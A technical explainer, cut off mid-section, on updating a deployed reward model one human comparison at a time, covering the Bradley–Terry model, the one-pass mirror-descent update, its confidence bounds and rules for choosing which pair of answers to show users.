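# Updating a Deployed Reward Model from Streaming Human Feedback

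## Reward models that keep learning while in use

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an AI system's answer and returns a number predicting how much people will like that answer. Developers of chat assistants rely on reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The standard way to use those choices to improve an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model toward answers with higher scores.

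In the simplest version of RLHF, developers finish training the reward model before the public uses the assistant. But people keep choosing between answers after release, and developers can use those choices to update the reward model. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of this in which comparisons arrive one at a time and the reward model changes after each one. It proposes a one-pass update, which uses each comparison once and then discards it. By contrast, developers who have published their methods mostly collect feedback for days or weeks and then train again.

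A reward model has two uses once an assistant is running. It can rank candidate answers: the language model drafts several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system shows the best. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) served answers this way to paid crowdworkers, most often choosing from 16 drafts, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early account of assistant training at the AI company Anthropic. The reward model can also be used to train the policy further, where "policy" means the language model viewed as a rule for producing answers. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores the finished text, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Bai and colleagues subtracted a small penalty from the score for drifting away from the starting policy.

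How quickly new feedback affects users depends on how the developer uses the reward model. If it ranks responses, a corrected score can change the ranking for the next prompt, but if it provides a training signal, the correction reaches users only after the developer has trained and released a new policy.

### From scores to preferences

People hand back choices and the reward model deals in scores, so the method needs a rule that connects them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption that dates from 1952. Write r(x, a) for the reward of answer a to prompt x. The chance that a person prefers a to a second answer a′ is then

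P(a preferred to a′) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, a′))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)),

where σ(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one answer scores 2.5 and the other 1.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the first answer 73 times in 100. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap counts. Adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so one score in isolation has no meaning.

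Bai and colleagues tested this assumption by plotting how often the higher-scoring answer won against the gap between the two scores. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the logistic curve closely, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident. The fit was worse among high-scoring answers, which is a problem because training pushes the policy to produce them.

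Labels are also noisier when the two answers are close in quality. In Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023), the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs in which they had marked one answer "significantly better". Agreement fell to 54.7%, close to chance, on pairs they had marked as negligibly different or unsure. A single comparison between two similar answers therefore carries little information.

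To prove anything about learning, theorists give the reward a simple shape. Li and colleagues assume it is linear:

r(x, a) = φ(x, a)·θ.

Here the feature map φ(x, a) is a fixed list of d numbers that the last layer of a language model produces for the prompt and answer together. The reward head θ is a list of d weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In the experiments, d is 4,096. The probability of preferring a over a′ depends only on the difference between their rewards, so it equals σ(z·θ), where z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′) is the feature difference.

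Learning means finding a θ that makes the observed choices likely. Let y = 1 if the person preferred a, and y = 0 otherwise. The logistic loss for one comparison is

ℓ(θ) = −y log σ(z·θ) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z·θ)).

Suppose there are two features, with z = (0.5, −1) and θ = (1.2, −0.4). Then z·θ = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, the gap from the earlier example. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person prefers a, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if the person prefers a′. Surprising choices produce a larger loss and so change θ more.

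Holding the features fixed is a simplification that makes the loss convex in θ. The proofs depend on this convexity, which ensures that the learner cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. Working systems usually have the same linear head but also train the network beneath it, so a theorem about θ covers only the head. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) put a linear head on the last layer of a nine-billion-parameter model and updated all the weights.

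### The deployment loop

Once the assistant is deployed, the reward model learns in rounds. In round t, a user sends a prompt x_t, and the system picks two candidate answers, a_t and a′_t, and shows both. The user's preference between them is the label y_t. The learner uses this label to update the reward head from θ_t to θ_(t+1) before the next prompt arrives. Li and colleagues call this setting deployment-time adaptation and treat updating the policy as optional. Even if the language model that drafts the candidates is fixed, changes in the reward model's scores are enough to change which answers users see.

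Users choose the prompts in this loop, and the developer's system chooses only the answers. The system therefore cannot select the prompt it would learn most from and has to wait for a user to send it. Both answers also go to a person who wanted help, so testing an unusual answer can give that person a worse response, a loss the theory counts as regret.

Active data collection removes both restrictions. The developer chooses the prompt as well as the two answers, typically where the reward model is most uncertain. Only the quality of the final policy matters, so a bad answer during collection uses up a label but does no other harm.

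With a fixed dataset, by contrast, the developer controls neither prompts nor answers, because all the comparisons exist before learning starts. This is the cheapest option to run, and it works for many purposes. Its weakness is that the comparisons cover answers from an earlier policy, while training moves the policy toward answers that the dataset may barely contain.

A reward model for a live product can become much less accurate on new comparisons within a few months. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared answers, and the team trained new reward models as batches of comparisons came in. On pre-recorded conversations, the reward model from September 2024 picked the preferred answer in 72.5% of that month's comparisons, but in only 55.8% to 57.5%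 of comparisons in the next three batches, from October to December. On comparisons that annotators made while chatting live with a character, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50.0% and 51.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

The reward model trained on all data up to December scored 74.2% on both the September and December batches of pre-recorded conversations, so the new data did not crowd out the old. Nie and colleagues credit this to keeping their annotation guidelines nearly constant. A reward model that went one month without updates lost most of its advantage over chance. The cause can't be determined from these figures, because the policy changed between batches and the prompts and people's tastes may have changed too.

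### Collecting in rounds and refitting

The common remedy is to collect feedback in rounds. After each round, the developer combines the new comparisons with the old ones and refits the reward model, which means estimating it again from all the data.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues updated their reward models roughly weekly for about five weeks. Each time, they collected comparisons from crowdworkers interacting with their newest policies, mixed these with the existing data, and trained new reward models and then new policies. They called this process "online" but warned that the term usually implies continuing to train the same model, whereas they trained a new one in each iteration. Their final dataset contained 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from the online phase and 96,000 from earlier phases.

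Another experiment tested whether the freshness of the data explained the improvement. Two training runs each used about 44,000 comparisons. The first drew only on the original collection, and the second on an even mixture of the original, intermediate and online data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant from the second run.

Meta adopted the same schedule for *Llama 2* in 2023. It collected annotations in weekly batches until it had more than 1.4 million comparisons, and trained five successive RLHF versions of the model. The team said it collected new comparisons before each version because reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers from a policy that has since changed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) described six rounds of training. Each round used all the preference data then available to train the reward model, while one method of training the policy directly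 on preferences used only the latest batches.

The published accounts from 2025 and 2026 show faster cycles and more kinds of evidence. The reward models in *CharacterFlywheel* still follow the older pattern, in which each one trains on all data up to its date. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Each update involved new post-training, including reinforcement learning on weighted reward signals. The April 2025 update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

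The code-editor company Cursor works on a much shorter cycle. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it can ship a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interaction, converts users' responses into reward signals, adjusts the model's weights and runs tests before release. Cursor has said that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version of Tab, its code-completion model, and gather the data for the next step. This is still batch learning, and it updates the policy rather than a reward model. Jackson and colleagues found the signal from users so noisy that they needed large batches to see progress, and any method that learns from single comparisons also has to deal with that noise.

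Research systems have begun to update the reward model without a full refit. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains the reward model further every few hundred steps, on fresh grades of the current policy's answers. A stronger AI model gives the grades, so the experiment tests the update schedule but not the use of human feedback. Asghari and colleagues update the reward model more often, after every batch of 64 comparisons, though a larger reward model stands in for the human raters. Neither paper describes a public product whose reward model changes after each user's choice.

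### What a refit costs

The argument for abandoning refits concerns the computation they require. After t comparisons, refitting means finding the θ that minimises the sum of all t losses, ℓ_1(θ) + … + ℓ_t(θ), which is called maximum likelihood estimation. No formula gives this θ directly, so a computer has to approach it by repeated small improvements.

Li and colleagues calculate the work for each refit by multiplying the number of improvement steps by the work per step. Reaching the minimum to within an error ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) steps, and each step goes through all t comparisons to compute the gradient of the whole sum. The tolerance ε must shrink as data accumulate, because the statistical error shrinks and a fixed optimisation error would eventually dominate it. Setting ε = 1/t avoids this and makes the number of steps about log t, so the total work is on the order of t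 log t. Storage grows in proportion to t, since every old comparison must be kept for the next refit.

Ignoring constant factors, the refit takes about 6,900 gradient evaluations at round 1,000 and about 13.8 million at round 1,000,000. That is 2,000 times as many, though each refit adds only one comparison. Starting from the previous estimate would save some steps, but every step would still process the full history.

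How much this matters depends on how often the developer refits. Suppose 200,000 comparisons arrive in total and each refit makes one pass over all those collected so far. Refitting after every 25,000 comparisons takes eight refits, which together process 900,000 comparisons, counting repeats. Refitting after every comparison would process about 20 billion. Asghari and colleagues face the same trade-off in their experiments, where the periodic version of RLHF restarts from the initial weights after every 25,600 comparisons. They note that shorter periods improve the result but require training more models, until the approach becomes "computationally onerous".

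A company that retrains weekly can manage the computation, and the theoretical count somewhat overstates how much is needed. The reward models in *Llama 2* were trained for a single pass over their data, because longer training led to overfitting, and Bai and colleagues typically did the same. The computation for a single pass grows in proportion to t, without the logarithmic factor. Storage is also modest, at least in the linear setting. A feature difference of 4,096 numbers takes about 16 kilobytes at ordinary precision, so a million comparisons fit into 16 gigabytes. A data centre can easily store that much, but it is a lot for a phone, and Li and colleagues have such small devices in mind when they call the growing computation and storage prohibitive. A developer who retrains the whole network, however, has to keep the original prompts and answers, because the features themselves change,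 and each pass over this data runs through billions of weights.

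## Updating the model from one comparison at a time

A refit needs all the old comparisons because no shorter summary reproduces the sum of their losses exactly. The one-pass update uses an approximation of that sum. Between rounds, the learner keeps only the current reward head θ_t and a d by d curvature matrix H_t, which summarizes how much information past comparisons have provided in each direction of feature space. The learner updates both with each new comparison, then discards the comparison.

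### What one comparison contributes

Write z_t for the feature difference between the two answers in round t, and y_t for the label. The gradient of the logistic loss, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, is

g_t(θ) = (σ(z_t·θ) − y_t) z_t.

The bracket is the prediction error. If the model gave the first answer a 90% chance of being preferred, the error is −0.1 when the person prefers that answer and 0.9 when the person prefers the second, which makes the gradient nine times as long. A feature with the same value for both answers has a zero entry in z_t, so its entry in the gradient is also zero.

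The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the loss bends. For one comparison it is

σ′(z_t·θ) z_t z_tᵀ,

where σ′(w) = σ(w)(1 − σ(w)) is the slope of the logistic function and z_t z_tᵀ is the d by d table of products of the entries of z_t. The label does not appear in it. How much a comparison reveals depends on the pair of answers and on the predicted preference, whichever way the person votes. The factor σ′ peaks at 0.25 when the model predicts 50% and drops to about 0.01 at 99%. A vote on a foregone conclusion reveals little about θ, because many different values of θ predict near certainty.

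The curvature matrix adds up these contributions on top of a starting amount λ in every direction:

H_t = λI + Σ σ′(z_i·θ_(i+1)) z_i z_iᵀ, summed over the past rounds i = 1, …, t − 1.

Here I is the identity matrix. The learner measures the length of a change v in the reward head as ‖v‖_H = √(vᵀHv), with H = H_t. By this measure, a change of a given size is longer in directions that past comparisons have covered well than in directions they have barely covered.

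### Approximating the past and keeping the newest loss

This way of storing the past comes from research on logistic bandits. A bandit problem is one of repeated choice in which the learner sees the outcome only of the option it picked. In the logistic kind the outcome is a yes or a no, such as a click on an advertisement, and its probability is the logistic function of a weighted sum of the option's features. A comparison between two answers has the same form, with z_t as the features. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2022), in *Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, proposed an update that amounts to choosing, as θ_(t+1), the θ in Θ that minimises

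ℓ_t(θ) + (1/2η) ‖θ − θ_t‖²_(H_t).

Θ is the set of allowed reward heads, usually all vectors no longer than some bound B, and η is a step size.

The second term approximates the sum of all past losses. A sum of many logistic losses is bowl-shaped, and a quadratic with the right curvature fits it well near the minimum. The current estimate θ_t is close to that minimum, and H_t supplies the curvature. The newest loss is kept exact because a quadratic fits a single logistic loss poorly. Far from zero, the logistic loss is nearly flat where the prediction was right and has a nearly constant slope where it was wrong, while a quadratic keeps curving.

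Some earlier methods also kept the computation per round constant, but they were less accurate. They replaced σ′ with the smallest value it could take for any allowed pair and any allowed θ. This treats every comparison as though its outcome had been almost certain, so it greatly underestimates how much information the learner has. Faury and colleagues instead evaluate σ′ at the learner's estimates, which keeps the accuracy close to that of a refit.

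Their update still requires solving an optimisation problem. No formula gives the minimiser, because θ appears both inside the logistic function and in the quadratic term, so it must be approximated iteratively. Getting within ε of it takes on the order of d² log(1/ε)² operations. Storage no longer grows with the number of comparisons, but the tolerance ε has to shrink over time, as it does for a refit, so the work per round grows with the logarithm of t.

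The simpler of their two algorithms has another drawback for a live product. It starts with a warm-up phase of forced exploration, whose length is proportional to the non-linearity coefficient κ, which is large when some preferences are near certain. Faury and colleagues note that this can mean picking options at random for the first few thousand rounds, and an assistant's users would receive those randomly picked answers. Their second algorithm has no warm-up. Before each update, it checks whether the slope σ′ could change too much. If so, it uses the comparison only to narrow the set of allowed θ. This happens for at most on the order of κ comparisons, and it never happened in their simulations.

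### From an inner loop to a formula

The obvious way to remove the inner loop is to replace the newest loss with its tangent at θ_t. The minimiser is then θ_t − ηH_t⁻¹g_t, an ordinary gradient step rescaled by the curvature matrix. This approximation loses accuracy because the tangent has a constant slope, while the true loss levels off as θ changes to fit the vote and the prediction error shrinks. The step therefore overshoots, most when the feature difference is large.

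Suppose θ = (0, 0), H is the identity, η = 1 and z = (4, 2), and one person prefers the first answer. The tangent step raises the predicted preference for that answer from 50% to 99.995%, while the exact minimisation raises it to 89%.

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Online (Multinomial) Logistic Bandit*, found a way to keep most of the benefit of the exact loss at the price of a gradient step. They go one term further in the expansion and replace the newest loss by

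ℓ_t(θ_t) + g_t·(θ − θ_t) + ½ σ′(z_t·θ_t) (z_t·(θ − θ_t))²,

with g_t evaluated at θ_t. This is a quadratic, and so is the term for the past, so their sum is a quadratic as well. Its curvature, multiplied by η, is

H̃_t = H_t + η σ′(z_t·θ_t) z_t z_tᵀ.

Setting the gradient of the sum to zero gives the minimiser directly, leaving aside for a moment the limit on the length of θ:

θ′ = θ_t − η H̃_t⁻¹ g_t.

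This formula differs from the tangent step only in using H̃_t instead of H_t, so the newest comparison damps its own effect. In the example, the formula raises the prediction to 84%, slightly below the 89% from exact minimisation. For smaller features, the two results are nearly the same. With z = (1, 0.5), both give 61.7%, while the tangent step gives 65.1%.

Both updates belong to online mirror descent, a family of rules in which each step balances reducing the newest loss against staying close to the current estimate. The version with the exact loss is "implicit" because its step depends on the gradient at the point where the step ends. The formula is the standard, explicit version. It uses the tangent to the loss and measures distance with H̃_t, which includes the curvature that the tangent lacks.

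Zhang and Sugiyama timed the methods on small artificial problems with two features and 20 possible actions. An algorithm that refits on all past data took 789 seconds in total, the update of Faury and colleagues took 9.8 seconds, and the closed-form update took 3.9 seconds. The last two methods had similar regret. Most of the time saved in this test comes from not refitting on all past data. The closed-form update then cuts the remaining time by more than half, and its analysis doesn't require a warm-up.

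### The five steps

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, brought this update to reward models. That was the title of the paper's first version, from February 2025, which Li and colleagues revised in June and October. Their Algorithm 1 runs once per comparison:

1. Compute the gradient g_t at the current estimate θ_t.
2. Form the temporary matrix H̃_t = H_t + η σ′(z_t·θ_t) z_t z_tᵀ.
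3. Take the step θ′ = θ_t − η H̃_t⁻¹ g_t.
4. If θ′ lies outside Θ, replace it by the nearest point of Θ, with H̃_t as the measure of distance. The result is θ_(t+1).
5. Update the curvature matrix to H_(t+1) = H_t + σ′(z_t·θ_(t+1)) z_t z_tᵀ.

Steps 2 and 5 evaluate the slope σ′ at different estimates. Step 2 has to use the old estimate because the new one does not exist yet. Step 5 replaces that provisional value with the slope at the new estimate. The difference matters when a vote is surprising. Suppose the model gave the first answer a 99% chance, H is the identity, z = (1, 0.5) and η = 1, and the person prefers the second answer. The update lowers the prediction to 96.7%. The slope is 0.0099 at the old estimate and 0.032 at the new one, so step 5 adds about three times as much information to the matrix as it would with the old slope. The error bound also depends on using the new estimate,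 because the inequality used to derive it produces the curvature there.

The projection in step 4 keeps θ in the range where the theory holds. Because distance is measured with H̃_t, the projection mostly changes θ in directions about which past comparisons give little information. The implementation for language models omits the projection.

The computation per round does not grow with t, but it does grow with d. At d = 4,096, the curvature matrix has about 16.8 million entries, so practical versions approximate it. *Efficient Multinomial Logistic Bandit via Frequent Directions* (2026), for example, uses a compressed sketch.

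### A worked update

In an illustrative example, the model has two features, θ = (0, 0), H is the identity and the step size is 1. The two answers differ by z = (1, 0.5), and the person prefers the first.

The model predicts 0.5, so the prediction error is −0.5 and the gradient is (−0.5, −0.25). The slope of σ at this prediction is 0.25, which gives a temporary matrix of I + 0.25zzᵀ. Because H is the identity, multiplying z by the inverse of this matrix only divides z by 1 + 0.25 × 1.25 = 1.3125, where 1.25 is the squared length of z. The new reward head is (0.5/1.3125)z, or about (0.381, 0.190). Its predicted preference for the first answer is σ(0.476), or 0.617. The slope at this new prediction is 0.236, so step 5 adds 0.236zzᵀ to the curvature matrix.

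A second user then sees the same pair and prefers the other answer, and a third agrees with the first. The table shows how the estimate changes over the three votes. The last column is the curvature of H in the direction of z.

| After | θ | Predicted preference for first answer | Curvature along z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| Vote for first answer | (0.381, 0.190) | 0.617 | 1.30 |
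| Vote for second answer | (−0.007, −0.003) | 0.498 | 1.61 |
| Vote for first answer | (0.255, 0.127) | 0.579 | 1.91 |

Two opposite votes almost cancel in the one-pass update, which depends slightly on their order. Here the later vote counts for a little more. A refit on the same two votes would return exactly (0, 0), because order doesn't affect a refit.

The model predicts a preference close to 50% at the start because it has no data, and again after two votes because the data are split. But the curvature has risen from 1.00 to 1.61 by then, so the third vote moves the prediction by 8 percentage points, compared with 12 for the first.

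When H is the identity, each update moves θ along z. Once H has grown unevenly, the update credits some features more than others for a vote. Suppose H has diagonal entries of 100 for the first feature and 1 for the second, and the new pair differs equally in both, so that z = (1, 1). Starting from θ = (0, 0), a vote for the first answer raises the first weight by 0.004 and the second by 0.40. Earlier comparisons already provided much evidence about the first weight, so the update attributes the preference almost entirely to the second feature.

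### How far the estimate can be from the truth

Assume that people vote according to the Bradley–Terry model with some fixed reward head θ* in Θ. Lemma 1 of Li and colleagues states that, with suitable η and λ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ in all rounds at once:

‖θ* − θ_t‖_(H_t) ≤ β_t, where β_t is of order √d (log(t/δ))².

The values of θ that satisfy this inequality form the confidence set, an ellipsoid centred on θ_t that is narrow in directions with high curvature and wide in the others. The radius β_t grows only logarithmically with t, while H_t grows with every informative comparison, so the set shrinks in each direction that the comparisons keep covering. The guarantee holds even if the learner chooses each pair based on all earlier data.

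For any pair of answers with feature difference z, the lemma limits the error in the estimated reward difference:

|z·(θ* − θ_t)| ≤ β_t √(zᵀH_t⁻¹z).

The right-hand side is the confidence width of that pair. In the worked example, the square root falls from 1.118 to 0.982 after the first vote and to 0.882 after the second. It stays at 1.118 for a pair with feature difference (0.5, −1), which is at right angles to the first pair's, because votes on the first pair give no information about this one.

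### Why the proof needs a forecaster

The proof begins by turning a distance into a difference of losses. A standard analysis of mirror descent shows that the squared error ‖θ_(t+1) − θ*‖², measured with H_(t+1), is at most a starting term plus 2η times

Σ ℓ_i(θ*) − Σ ℓ_i(θ_(i+1)), summed over i = 1, …, t,

plus some correction terms. The sum compares the true reward head with the learner's estimates on the comparisons seen so far. If the estimates do not beat θ* by much, they cannot be far from it.

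The advantage of θ_(i+1) over θ* can persist over many rounds because the learner computed θ_(i+1) after seeing the label y_i. We therefore can't bound it by assuming that it averages out, as we could for a fixed θ, which never has a lower expected loss than θ*. In the worked example, suppose the truth is θ* = (0, 0), so that each vote is a coin toss. On the first comparison, θ* has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The updated estimate gives probability 0.617 to whichever answer the person chose, so its loss is 0.483. The gap is 0.210 whatever the vote, so it doesn't tend to average out to zero.

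To deal with this, the proof inserts a prediction that the learner could have made before seeing the label. Faury and colleagues obtain it by running the update with a loss for each of the two possible labels at once. Zhang and Sugiyama instead average the predicted preferences of many possible reward heads, spread around θ_i in a bell-shaped distribution that is wider where H_i is small. Li and colleagues use Zhang and Sugiyama's prediction, which the algorithm never has to compute because it is used only in the proof.

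The difference of losses is now the sum of two parts. The first part compares θ* with the forecaster. Neither depends on y_i, so the argument about luck applies, and a concentration inequality limits how far the forecaster's loss can fall below that of θ*. The second part compares the forecaster with θ_(i+1) and measures how much θ_(i+1) gains from being fitted to y_i. Its bound is a term of order d log t plus a multiple of Σ‖θ_(i+1) − θ_i‖²_(H_i), the total squared movement of the estimate. In the coin-toss example the forecaster predicts 0.5, so the first part is zero and the second part equals the whole gap of 0.210.

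The movement term alone would spoil the bound, but the analysis of mirror descent also gives a negative term of the same form. Zhang and Sugiyama noticed that earlier work had discarded this negative term. It cancels the movement term and also offsets the error from replacing the newest loss with a quadratic, which makes the closed-form update safe. The remainder is of order d, up to logarithms, and its square root gives the √d in the lemma.

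The cancellation works only if λ is large. Lemma 1 sets η = ½ log 2 + BL + 1 and λ = 84√2 η(dL² + BL³), where L is the largest length of a feature vector. With B = L = 1 and d = 4,096, the step size is about 2.3 and λ is about 1.1 million. One comparison adds at most 1 to the curvature in any direction, so the first vote would move a prediction from 0.5 to no more than about 0.500001. With the explicit constants at the end of the proof, the confidence set would not exclude any allowed θ during the first 50 million comparisons. The lemma shows how the error scales with d and t, but a developer could not use its settings. Li and colleagues did not use them in their experiments, where the damping value corresponding to λ grows over time but never exceeds 0.8.

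### Tighter and broader versions

Later work has reduced the radius. *Improved Online Confidence Bounds for Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) studies choices among several options, such as a user picking one answer from a list, and also keeps the computation per round constant. The previous bound for such updates was of order B√d log t log K, where K is the largest number of possible outcomes. Its published version reduces this to √(d log t) + B√d. A pairwise reward model compares only two answers, so K is fixed and the gain would come from the factors B and log t. The proof of Lemma 1 takes its bounds for both parts of the loss difference from the same line of research, so some of the improvement should carry over. The lemma's large λ would need separate work.

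Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Bandits*, extend the update beyond yes-or-no feedback to any outcome whose average is a known function of a weighted sum of features, including counts that follow a Poisson distribution. They prove nearly optimal regret with constant time and memory per round, and show that the one-pass estimate is about as accurate as maximum likelihood. A product that records how often users return to an answer, as well as which answer they prefer, would need this broader kind of model.

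Another approach is to keep the full estimate but compute it less often. *Bellman-Centric Learning* (2026), which deals with rewards that depend on several previous actions, relates its update to "rarely-switching" algorithms, which change their policy only a limited number of times. This is closer to the batch retraining companies already do. It suits a developer who can store the data and tolerate a delay, whereas the one-pass update responds to every vote.

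### Starting from a trained model

The published algorithm starts from θ_1 = (0, …, 0) and H_1 = λI. A reward model with θ = 0 gives every answer the same score, so its first ranking is arbitrary. A company that releases an assistant normally has a trained reward head already and would want to start there. The theory permits this if the developer chose the starting point without using labels from the new stream. Zhang and Sugiyama let the first estimate be any point in the allowed set, and the proof of Lemma 1 needs only that any two allowed reward heads are at most 2B apart.

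Carrying over only θ, however, lets the first few votes overwrite the training. Suppose the trained model predicts a preference of 73.1% for a pair with z = (1, 0.5), based on 1,000 comparisons of that pair, and the first user after release votes the other way. With a step size of 1, that vote lowers the prediction to 56.6% if H is reset to the identity, but only to 73.0% if H includes the curvature from the 1,000 training comparisons.

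A developer who fitted the reward head by maximum likelihood can build H afterwards in one pass through the training data, adding σ′(z·θ)zzᵀ for each comparison. Lemma 1 then also requires a bound on the error of the trained θ, as measured by the new H. If the developer instead trained the reward head with Algorithm 1, training has already produced both θ and H, and the first vote after release is the next round of the algorithm. Lemma 1 then applies unchanged, as long as the training labels and the users' votes follow the same θ*.

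That condition may well fail, since paid annotators and users can want different things. The reward models behind Meta's AI characters lost most of their advantage over chance on new comparisons within a month. A large inherited H slows the model's correction of such a mismatch, because old comparisons still count heavily in its estimate of what present users want. The developer could shrink H before release to speed up correction, but the model would lose some protection against noisy votes.

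θ and H are also tied to one feature map, and Li and colleagues name the fixed feature map as a limitation of their analysis. A developer who expects to retrain the network beneath the reward head will have to rebuild both, and so has reason to archive the comparisons even though the update itself never looks at them again.

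## Choosing which two answers to show

The one-pass update gets no information from two answers with identical features, and little from a pair that differs only in ways earlier comparisons have covered. The choice of pairs therefore affects how fast the reward model improves after release, and it also determines which answers users receive. A system that always shows the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain will often give a poor answer to someone who wanted help. Always showing the two highest-scoring answers serves users well according to the model's current estimates, but the system may never collect the feedback that would reveal an underrated third answer.

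Theorists call this problem a contextual dueling bandit. In each round, the learner picks two options and observes only which one wins. The context is what the learner knows before it picks, which here is the user's prompt.

### Counting the loss

Li and colleagues measure success in deployment by regret, the total reward lost by not showing the best answer:

Reg_T = Σ [ r(x_t, a*_t) − ½ (r(x_t, a_t) + r(x_t, a′_t)) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

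Here a*_t is the best available answer to prompt x_t, and a_t and a′_t are the two answers the system shows. If the best answer has a reward of 1.0 and the system shows it beside one with a reward of 0.2, the round adds 0.4 to the regret. A round adds no regret only if both answers are as good as the best. Nobody observes true rewards, so regret is used in proofs and simulations, and a company can't calculate it from its logs.

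Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, count the loss from only one of the two answers. They reason that users take the better answer, so a poor alternative does no harm. By this measure, the round above has zero loss if the good answer is in the counted position. Their algorithm uses the other position to explore, filling it with an answer drawn uniformly at random.

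Li and colleagues object that both answers have to be good for the user to have a good experience. Their measure, the average loss of the two answers, is also mathematically stricter. Because losses are never negative, a limit on the average also limits each answer's loss to twice that amount, while a limit on one answer's loss doesn't limit the other's. The average suits a product that shows two answers side by side and asks the user to read both. Counting only one answer would suit a product that shows a main answer and keeps the alternative behind a button.

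### Two published rules

Li and colleagues have published two rules, and both combine an answer's estimated reward with the confidence width from Lemma 1. Below, s_t(a) is the current score of answer a, and W_t(a, a′) = β_t √(zᵀH_t⁻¹z) is the confidence width of a pair.

The second version of the paper picks a leader and then a challenger:

a_t = the answer with the largest s_t(a),

a′_t = the answer with the largest s_t(a) + W_t(a, a_t).

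The challenger is the answer with the highest reward relative to the leader that the data allow. An answer can be chosen because its estimated reward is close to the leader's or because its reward is still uncertain.

The first version of the paper, which adapts a strategy by Saha (2021), draws up a shortlist instead. It keeps answer a only if

s_t(a) − s_t(a′) + W_t(a, a′) ≥ 0 for every other answer a′,

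which means that the data have not yet shown any other answer to be better. From the shortlist it shows the pair with the largest confidence width.

Under both rules, the pair's uncertainty limits the round's regret. With the leader and challenger rule, if the true reward differences lie within the confidence widths, the best answer beats the leader by at most s_t(a*) − s_t(a_t) + W_t(a*, a_t). The challenger is the answer that maximises this expression when substituted for a*, and its score is no higher than the leader's, so the leader's loss is at most W_t(a_t, a′_t). Similarly, the challenger's loss is at most twice that width, so the round's regret is at most 1.5 times that width. For the shortlist rule, the factor is 2. A round can therefore have high regret only when the pair is uncertain, and a vote on that pair reduces the uncertainty.

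*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that existing guarantees for online exploration grow exponentially with some model parameters, and proposes a different way of sampling pairs, with a regret bound that is polynomial in all the parameters.

The rules also depend on the multiplier β_t. The value the lemma gives is so large that, for millions of comparisons, every answer would stay on the shortlist and the system would show the most uncertain pair regardless of quality. A developer has to choose a smaller multiplier by trial and error, and the lemma then no longer guarantees that the true reward differences lie within the widths.

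### A worked case

Suppose the language model has drafted three answers to a prompt, with scores of 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.2 for C. Past comparisons have covered the difference between A and B well, so the width of that pair is 0.05. They have covered C less well, so the width of either pair that includes C is 0.5.

A is the leader. The table gives each answer's score plus its width relative to A, first with these widths and then with C's widths raised to 0.9.

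| Answer | Score | Score plus width, C at 0.5 | Score plus width, C at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.10 |

With C's widths at 0.5, no answer can overtake A, so the challenger is A itself. The shortlist rule also leaves only A, because B trails it by 0.1 with a width of 0.05, and C trails it by 0.8 with a width of 0.5. The system therefore shows A either alone or twice. The feature difference is then zero, so the reward model learns nothing from the round.

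This is the right outcome if the widths are valid, because A must then be the best of the three. If the developer set the multiplier too low and C is better, the mistake can persist, because repeating the prompt gives the system no new evidence about C. Only comparisons on other prompts can correct the mistake, by changing the reward head that all prompts share.

With C's widths at 0.9, C could be better than A, and it becomes the challenger. It also returns to the shortlist, but B does not. Both rules now show A and C. If the scores are correct, the round adds 0.4 to the regret, but it also provides information about C.

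The two rules can also choose different pairs. Suppose the widths are 0.3 for A and B, 0.85 for A and C, and 0.8 for B and C. B's score plus width is 1.2 and C's is 1.05, so the challenger rule shows A and B. All three answers are on the shortlist, and the shortlist rule shows A and C because they form the most uncertain pair. By the current scores, the challenger rule loses 0.05 in this round and the shortlist rule loses 0.4. The shortlist rule chooses among shortlisted answers by uncertainty alone, so it can leave out the highest-scoring answer if two others make a more uncertain pair. It also requires more computation. For 16 drafts, it needs the widths of all 120 pairs, while the challenger rule needs only 15.

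Neither rule can select an answer that the language model has not generated. The theory takes a maximum over all available answers, but nobody can search every possible text, so a working system applies the rule to a limited number of samples. If the samples are all alike, no pair is informative.

### Random, best-two and best-and-worst pairs

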